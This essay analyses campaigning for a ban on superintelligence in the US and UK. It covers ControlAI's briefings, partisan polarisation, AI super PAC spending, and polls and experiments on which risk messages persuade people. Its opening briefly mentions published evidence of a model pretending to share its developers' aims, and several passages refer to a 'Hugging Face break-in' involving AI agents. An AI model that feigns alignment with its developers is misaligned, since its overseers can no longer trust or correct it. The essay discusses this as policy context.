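The first two can fail even among AI researchers. Many had agreed that the world should stop and take notice if a model ever pretended to share its developers' aims. When Anthropic published evidence of a model doing something like this, experts spent the following days debating whether it was the warning they had meant.

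Lawmakers noticed the July break-in, which was much easier to recognise, but many of them fitted it to a worry they already had. The bill that Klobuchar discussed with Cruz that September dealt with nuclear and biological threats that AI might enable, although no terrorist had directed the agents at Hugging Face. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who had earlier proposed compulsory tests for loss of control, opened an investigation into OpenAI. Trump and Johnson kept talking about China. At the 2025 hearing, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, had also moved from rogue AI to China, playing a clip from *The Matrix* in which people fight an AI army and then warning that China was trying to dominate AGI (US Congress, 2025).

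Elmore's third condition was not met at all. By the end of September, kill switches, audits, a duty of care, a new committee and a ban had all been proposed, but members had not agreed on which should come first. This fits Segerie's view that officials learn the right lesson from an accident only if someone has prepared them for it.

It doesn't prove him right, because members who already understood the danger may have sought out campaigners. ControlAI could investigate this using its records of which congressional offices it briefed before July. A researcher could match each briefed member with an unbriefed one of the same party, seniority and committee work, then compare what the two said in September. If briefed members talked about losing control of AI much more often than their matches, and less about China, the briefings had probably prepared them. If both groups reacted alike, their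 statements were prompted by events rather than the briefings.

### How an issue becomes partisan

The objection that acknowledgment will provoke a backlash rests largely on what happened with climate change. *Party Cues in the News* (2021), by Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, found that American news coverage of climate change often included messages from Democratic politicians but seldom showed Republican politicians denying the science. The Democratic messages also came before the growth of scepticism among Republican voters. On this account, Republican voters saw that Democrats cared about climate change and moved the other way, without needing their own leaders to call it a hoax.

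Timing alone can't prove this, because companies and think tanks were also promoting doubt in those years. But if Merkley and Stecula are right, sincere statements of concern that come mostly from one party can turn the other party's voters against a cause. A public list of signers could have the same effect, because reporters can easily count the names by party.

Events in the autumn of 2026 resemble the start of that process. The most prominent supporters of a ban are Sanders and Casar, the chair of the Progressive Caucus, who presented their bill as a priority for a Democratic Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The day before they introduced it, Trump told the United Nations "We will only encourage superintelligence", which Casar quoted back at him. Republican voters have therefore heard the left propose a ban and their own president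 encourage superintelligence, which is a stronger push than the one Merkley and Stecula describe.

Trump also ordered government documents to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", apparently unaware that the term already had a meaning. If this usage spreads, some voters will think a ban on superintelligence means a ban on AI. Campaigners would then have to explain what they want to ban before they could argue for banning it.

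Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reports that some congressional Republicans have already dismissed talk of extinction as a money grab by AI companies. Their scepticism differs from scepticism about climate change because they distrust Anthropic and OpenAI more than they distrust Democrats. They might therefore be more receptive to a warning from a scientist with no shares in an AI company than to one from a chief executive.

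Other Republicans, however, have shown concern about AI. According to Miotti, Vice President JD Vance told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". Nathaniel Moran is one of three chairs of the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, which had more than two dozen members in November. Cruz hopes the two parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Few of these Republicans have endorsed a ban, but they make it hard for voters to conclude that only Democrats worry about AI.

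### Party in Britain and in the polls

ControlAI's British signers range from John McDonnell on the Labour left to Sir Desmond Swayne on the Conservative right, and include Liberal Democrats, Plaid Cymru's Ben Lake and peers with no party. Each party's share of the signers is more informative than the range of names. Labour has a little over 60% of the seats in the Commons, so if party made no difference, about 27 of the 44 MPs on the May list would be Labour. The Labour and Conservative shares of the 12 backers of NC12, the amendment on shutting down data centres, were close to those parties' shares of the Commons.

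García Martínez expected Conservative and Labour politicians to react differently to her briefings. After more than 140 briefings, she found that party mattered less than factors such as a background in computing, an interest in problems like climate change that require international cooperation, or a child who works in technology. She gives every party the same message, because politicians who discover that she told their opponents something else will stop trusting her.

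Her experience is encouraging evidence of what lawmakers think in private, but weaker evidence about backlash, which begins when they see who else is speaking in public. British Conservatives have also had little reason to turn against the cause, because a Labour MP introduced the bill to ban superintelligence and a Labour government opposed it. A Conservative can therefore support the ban and embarrass the government at the same time, whereas a Republican in Congress who supported a ban would embarrass a president of her own party.

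General unease about AI did not divide American voters by party in 2025, when the Pew Research Center found that about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. If 47% of Americans lean Democratic and all of them gave that answer, about a third of everyone else must have given it too. The true Republican share was presumably higher, because Democrats are unlikely to have been unanimous.

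People who are uneasy about AI do not necessarily support a ban, and a party's leaders can change voters' support for a ban without changing their unease. An experiment could measure this influence. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, have both publicly supported prohibiting superintelligence, so researchers could truthfully tell one group of Republicans about Sanders's support, tell a second about Bannon's, and name no supporters to a third. If support were much lower in the group told about Sanders, campaigners should recruit Republican sponsors before publicising any bill. If all three groups answered similarly, the fear of a backlash would seem exaggerated, at least until the issue became more familiar.

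### The political spending groups

Campaign spending can also associate an issue with a party. Super PACs are political committees that can legally spend unlimited sums on US elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other on AI in 2026. The investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back Leading the Future, which favors light federal regulation. Public First, which favors stricter rules, has received money from Anthropic.

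Both networks tried to avoid choosing a party. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future has a Republican arm and a Democratic one. Public First also supported candidates from both parties. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the networks' results.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
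|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on the Alex Bores race | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The win rates are weak evidence of what voters think of AI, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The contest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, was a more direct fight. He lost a Democratic primary in June although Public First spent nearly twice as much as its rival. A member of Congress could reasonably conclude that antagonizing the industry is politically risky, even in a party whose voters want regulation.

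In November, however, most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest loss was in South Carolina, where two committees linked to the industry spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. But Republicans were losing nearly everywhere that night, so her defeat shows little about AI in particular. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the industry's committees were changing tactics before the vote because of hostility from both parties.

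The largest individual donors split their money less evenly between the parties than the committees did. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns. Democrats won by campaigning against technology companies. Doing so again in 2028 would help elect people who favour regulation, but voters may come to see AI regulation as something Democrats do to Republican donors. That would make it harder to find the 11 Republican senators needed to override a veto.

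### Signs of polarisation

Neither the statements of September nor the election shows that the parties have settled into opposing camps. Five changes would suggest that they are doing so:

- **The gap between the parties grows when pollsters repeat a question.** It should appear first among people who follow politics closely, since they hear most of what party leaders say. A gap on a ban would matter more than one on data centres.
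- **Republicans leave joint bills.** Lori Trahan, a Democrat, may go ahead with a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. This could be an early case, but her revision would also let states keep stricter laws of their own, which is an older quarrel between the parties.
- **The Republican share of lawmakers who take the risk seriously falls.** Amram plans to update his count every week, so a break in the trend should be visible. Republicans who stop mentioning the subject would be as worrying as those who reject it.
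- **Candidates use acknowledgment as an attack.** A Republican who loses a primary after her opponent ties her to Sanders would frighten many others into silence.
- **Donors sort themselves by party.** Leading the Future could close its Democratic arm, or Public First could give up on Republicans.

Campaigners have some control over the order in which people speak. Merkley and Stecula's findings suggest that the first well-known names matter a great deal, because voters use them to decide which party the issue belongs to. An organisation collecting signatures can hold back its list until it has names from both parties. Nobody could do that in September 2026, because each politician reacted to Coxon separately, and the proposal for a ban that drew the most attention came from one of the most left-wing members of the Senate.

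## One demand or several: surveys and message experiments

The Sanders–Casar bill would do much more than ban superintelligence, while ControlAI's draft for Congress would do only that. This difference reflects two choices that any campaign on AI has to make, which dangers to talk about and what to ask for. A campaigner could talk only about extinction and ask for compulsory incident reports, or talk about jobs, children and war and ask only for a ban. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement came close to the second approach. ControlAI talks only about extinction and ultimately wants only a ban on superintelligence.

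### The case for a single message

ControlAI's main reason is that it fears supporters who aren't worried about extinction will settle for half-measures. A parent who fears that a chatbot will harm her child may be content with age limits, and a worker who fears for his job may be content with retraining. Neither has much reason to keep pressing for a ban once it becomes expensive. Miotti and colleagues therefore avoid encouraging a general dislike of AI.

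Campaigning on a single subject also helps stop staff from drifting to other topics. ControlAI excludes other subjects from its count of lawmakers' declarations, and it treats staff time spent promoting topics such as job loss or autonomous weapons as a failure. Alfour thinks AI safety organisations constantly find respectable reasons to work on anything except telling people about extinction. A strict count makes this drift easy to notice, though a campaign for incident reporting could count its supporters just as strictly.

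Alfour also argues on moral grounds that people who work on AI policy and believe AI may kill everyone should say so, even if another message would win more support. Survey results cannot refute this argument, but it only requires campaigners to be open about extinction, which they could do while also talking about other harms.

ControlAI ran three short campaigns between its founding in October 2023 and the middle of 2024, on the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes. It has worked only on extinction risk since late 2024, though Miotti and colleagues say the deepfake campaign was sincere and that they are proud of it.

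Alfour's account suggests that a change of method seems to have mattered at least as much to the later signatures as this change of subject. He says that ControlAI began its work on superintelligence with traditional methods and that the results were still unclear. They improved when it adopted the Direct Institutional Plan, with its systematic briefings.

The deepfake campaign exposed ControlAI to lasting suspicion about its motives. A critic later accused the group of exaggerating the problem of deepfakes with cherry-picked statistics, and guessed that its real aim was to slow AI down. Alfour rejected the accusation. Whoever is right, a group that worries most about extinction will attract this suspicion whenever it campaigns on something else.

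### Does the environmental movement show the cost of a wide agenda?

Miotti and colleagues also cite the environmental movement as a warning. They argue that it has mostly failed to achieve its goals despite enormous public attention, partly because it recruits anyone with warm feelings about the environment. They say its ties to anti-capitalist groups lead it to oppose nuclear power, carbon capture and market-based policies that would help with climate change.

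This example is weak evidence. Cutting emissions means replacing the fuels that power most of the economy, and a perfectly focused movement would have faced the same obstacle. Some environmental groups opposed nuclear power long before climate change was a major public issue, so their opposition reflected an older goal rather than a loss of focus on climate. The Big Ask's success in Britain also shows that a broad alliance can make a narrow request.

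Others draw the opposite lesson from the same movement. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), a writer from Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, credits climate campaigners with turning scattered concerns into one global call for action, which AI campaigners have yet to do. A movement also doesn't need to be liked to make progress. Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a randomised trial in Britain in which some people read an article about disruptive protests. Readers became less likely to call themselves environmentalists, but more likely to support environmental policies and to name the environment as a top national problem. Their concern about climate change did not measurably change.

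ControlAI's example does support the narrower warning that allies can block solutions they dislike. Someone who fights data centres because of her electricity bill might oppose a ban on superintelligence that lets companies keep building data centres for other kinds of AI.

### The case for a wider agenda

Such allies include more than 800 community groups in 49 American states that are organising against data centres. Local opposition stalled over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. Advocates of a wider agenda contrast that protest with a petition in one small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre.

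That contrast is unfair, because signing a petition is much easier than travelling to a protest. ControlAI's email campaign is a fairer comparison. By spring 2026 about 30,000 of its supporters, most of them American, had contacted their lawmakers about extinction risk. So some people do act on the subject, but reaching them took around 200 million views of ControlAI's material in the United States, or very roughly 7,000 views for each person.

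AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* argues that companies will keep the upper hand unless people come to see AI as something that affects their material lives instead of an abstract technical subject.

Smaller measures might also reduce the risk sooner. One of Alfour's critics thinks that better tests of dangerous behaviour and more support for the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, could achieve more than calls for an immediate moratorium. The critic also noticed that a speech on superintelligence by Ben Lake, one of Alfour's best supporters, relied heavily on experiments by Apollo, which tests AI systems for worrying behaviour. Alfour had dismissed this kind of work as a way of avoiding the real issue.

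ControlAI gives itself a 10% chance of securing an international ban with $50 million a year. Suppose a ban would remove all of the extinction risk, and the same money would have a 60% chance of securing a package of smaller measures, such as testing. On this rough calculation, the package would be the better choice if it removed more than a sixth of the risk. ControlAI presumably thinks it would remove far less, because testing a system doesn't stop a company from building the next one, but someone optimistic about testing could easily think it would remove more.

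Negotiation is another difficulty. If ministers reject a ban and offer compulsory testing, a campaigner who has called testing a half-measure must either refuse it or seem to back down. In practice, ControlAI is more flexible. It asked British lawmakers to support binding regulation, helped to draft emergency powers over data centres, and included licensing in its written plan. Its main worry is that a government will make one concession and consider the matter closed. Campaigners can reduce that risk by accepting the concession and saying, on the same day, what it leaves out.

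### Slowing down or banning

This dispute became public in September 2026. After Coxon's resignation, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies and international cooperation. Miotti replied that merely slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat".

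Miotti's claim is too strong, because it holds only if the extra time would make no difference. If a three-year delay let researchers reduce the chance of losing control of superintelligence from 30% to 25%, for example, it would remove a sixth of the danger. It would also give ControlAI three more years to win a ban.

A better argument for him to make is that a slowdown has no stopping point. The companies would still intend to build superintelligence and would largely decide for themselves when it was safe. If the slowdown were voluntary, each would also have a reason to abandon it as soon as a rival pulled ahead. And lawmakers who had just begun to worry might conclude that the companies had the problem under control.

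The two proposals overlap more than the argument suggests. Miotti says other AI development could continue under a ban, but he and his colleagues have also told donors to expect much slower progress in general-purpose AI, so a ban would include a slowdown.

A ban and a compulsory slowdown would also need similar enforcement. Miotti wants a coalition of countries to ban superintelligence at home, make agreements with other countries, and verify compliance using the West's control over advanced chips and computing power. For a compulsory slowdown, governments would also have to check who was training what, and they could then use the same inspectors and chip tracking to enforce a ban. A campaigner for a ban would therefore have good reason to support a compulsory slowdown, but much less reason to welcome a promise by company heads to pace themselves.

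### What surveys show people worry about

Polls usually find that people worry most about present and personal harms from AI. In Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, 60% worried about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment. Gallup (2026) found that job losses remain one of Americans' top concerns about AI. Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025) reports that 49% of 2,036 Americans expected significant job losses and over 75% wanted rules to protect children who use AI.

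In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), a poll of more than 10,000 Americans, the main reasons people gave in their own words for distrusting AI were inaccurate information, misuse by malicious people, and too little control and regulation. Extinction was not among these main reasons either.

How much people worry is harder to say. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that results depend heavily on the wording of the question, the sample and the timing. The table combines the open Gallup question that Segerie cites with a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, described by GZERO Media (2026), and Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*, a survey of 1,509 Americans in the summer of 2025.

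| What pollsters asked | Share worried about AI |
|---|---|
| Name America's most important problem | About 1% |
| Rank your top concerns for the next five years | Just over a third |
| How concerned are you about losing human oversight of AI? ("very" or "extremely") | 58% |
| The same question, counting "somewhat" as well | 85% |

The last two figures come from the same answers. Someone who compared the 85% with a later poll that counted only "very" and "extremely" could report a sharp drop in concern even if nobody had changed their mind.

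A mistake of this kind may explain a claim that public concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. An advocate of a wider agenda attributed this finding to the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI. If it were true, concern would have fallen sharply during years in which campaigners were trying to raise it by warning about extinction.

Seismic's survey can't show that, because Seismic conducted it only once, in June 2025. The press release reports no trend in concern about loss of control. Its only 67% figure is the share of parents who would worry if their child developed a romantic relationship with an AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also contradict the claim in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Two of them work at Seismic, and the paper cites Seismic's survey as evidence that concern about loss of control is "holding steady"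 at around 60%. If 67% and 36% are both real results, at least one must come from another survey, and nobody has shown that the questions and samples matched. Campaigners should stop using the figure.

### Which messages move the public

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues also tested 18 messages about AI, covering six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

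The researchers suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They anticipate the objection that the 1983 television film *The Day After* moved public opinion by showing a nuclear war. They reply that people had already seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered cities burning in the Second World War.

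Forced choices show which message people prefer, but not whether the others work. Someone who found the extinction message alarming, but the jobs message slightly more alarming, would count against the extinction message every time the two appeared together. The focus groups also showed a problem with jobs as the winning theme, because people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

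To measure willingness to act, Social Change Lab ran a British trial in March 2026 that randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, eleven in all. (The group had planned for about 1,600 participants across Britain and the United States in its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*.) On its index of how well each harm mobilised people, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest score. The scores are index points, not percentages of people willing to act. More than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

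A plain message about extinction did badly in both tests. Their results on jobs differed, which suggests that people do not always act on a worry they share. In the British trial, people who felt angry were more likely to act, but people who felt anxious were not. Job losses may make people more anxious than angry, whereas people can direct their anger at a company that takes their town's water.

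Neither test supports the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk became more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms. This doesn't rule out distraction in a parliament, where a debate on superintelligence takes time that members could have spent on deepfakes. The experiments also didn't test ControlAI's opposite fear, that people who hear about jobs and deepfakes will lose sight of extinction.

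### Making extinction concrete

Several results suggest that extinction is a weak message because campaigners usually present it as an abstract possibility. In Social Change Lab's trial, reading about AI-enabled warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an older experiment in which the most compelling story was about a single victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It did better than real news reports, even though it was invented and set in the future.

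Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) gives the clearest example. Engagious, an American research firm, played scripts about AI to groups of conservatives and liberals, who registered their reactions with dials. In July the script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the quotations with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer struck them as scaremongering.

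This was not a randomised experiment, and focus groups are small. The August groups also contained different people, and Engagious changed other parts of the script. But the result fits the explanation that Trippenbach and colleagues give for *The Day After*. The Hugging Face break-in may do for a warning about superintelligence what pictures of Hiroshima did for the film, though it killed nobody and will seem much less frightening.

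ControlAI could follow this advice without widening its agenda by still talking about extinction but starting with something that has already happened. That would be a substantial change, because the British statement relies entirely on warnings from scientists and company heads, and that kind of evidence failed to persuade American conservatives.

The policy results are less helpful to ControlAI. Engagious asked about six measures, including government testing, compulsory incident reports, kill switches and stronger export controls on chips. People supported them whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaigner who wants only those measures doesn't need to mention extinction. A ban was not among the six, so the groups can't show whether a ban needs fear of extinction to win support, as ControlAI believes. Some conservative men worried that American rules would leave China free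 to go ahead, and most of these men favoured a binding international agreement.

A message's tone may affect which policy people support. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a fearful message about existential risk had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development, while a hopeful one increased support for regulation the most. A campaign for a ban may therefore need a more fearful message than a campaign for testing.

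A simple experiment would settle most of this. Researchers could give some voters a message about jobs, some a message about children and some an account of Hugging Face that ends with extinction, then ask them all to support a ban. Next, they could offer a weaker substitute, such as licensing, and see who still wanted the ban. If voters who read about jobs switched much more often than those who read about extinction, ControlAI would be right that a wide agenda attracts supporters who won't stay. If all three groups switched equally often, ControlAI would lose its main reason for using a single message.

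### Voters and briefed lawmakers

These experiments don't show that ControlAI is using the wrong message on lawmakers. Voters in a message test read a few sentences, whereas a lawmaker in a briefing has perhaps half an hour, can ask questions, and regards national security as part of her job. About half of the British lawmakers whom ControlAI briefed signed, despite warnings that the word "extinction" would put them off. Nobody has compared these briefings with ones about jobs or children, so a different message might have worked better.

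People who already know the subject may be harder to persuade than either group. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which AI experts read short pieces on AI safety. They generally liked the pieces, especially an extract by Stuart Russell on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the aims its makers intend. But they became only slightly more worried, and the change was small enough to be due to chance. If the specialists who advise ministers react the same way, they will be harder to win over than backbenchers.

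Telling lawmakers about extinction and voters about jobs would fit the evidence, but both groups read the same newspapers. An MP who found ControlAI running adverts about unemployment might stop trusting it. García Martínez gives every party the same message for the same reason. A campaign can avoid this problem by leading with the same incident for both audiences.

### Asking for less at first

As a compromise, many campaigners favour making a broad request first and asking for the ban later, as ControlAI's British campaign did. A broad request is easier to sign, and a lawmaker who has signed may listen to the next one. But it also gives the government an easy way to divide the signers. If ministers introduced licensing for advanced AI, that could satisfy signers who had never wanted a ban.

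Whether the compromise is fair to early signers depends on what they knew. ControlAI had published its plan for a ban and later advertised its draft bill beside the statement, so it was not hiding its aim. But the first lawmakers signed before the plan came out, and few busy politicians read a campaign's other documents before signing its statement. Alfour wants campaigners to tell lawmakers about both the danger of superintelligence and the policies needed to prevent it. Any adviser who did so told signers what they needed to know. If an adviser left out the ban for fear of losing a signature, ControlAI fell short of its own standard of honesty.

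Starting with a different harm is harder to defend. Some advocates hope that parents who join a campaign about chatbots and children will gradually learn why more powerful systems are dangerous. Those parents might reasonably feel tricked on learning that the organisers had wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligence all along. Opponents are watching for this kind of tactic. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public* cites what appears to be Social Change Lab's trial as evidence that the extinction message has largely failed, and accuses organisations of surveying the public for "whatever messages will turn people against AI". That accusation is easy to believe when campaigners choose their subjects by how well they score in message tests.

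ControlAI would lose some signatures by telling people its final aim at the start, but it could still make its requests one at a time. It could say in each briefing that it wants a ban, explain that signing the statement doesn't commit anyone to supporting one, and keep separate public lists of those who have signed for regulation and those who have signed for prohibition. The September letter to Burnham already serves as the second list, because everyone on it chose to ask for the ban. ControlAI or a journalist might still quote the older list's total as support for prohibition.
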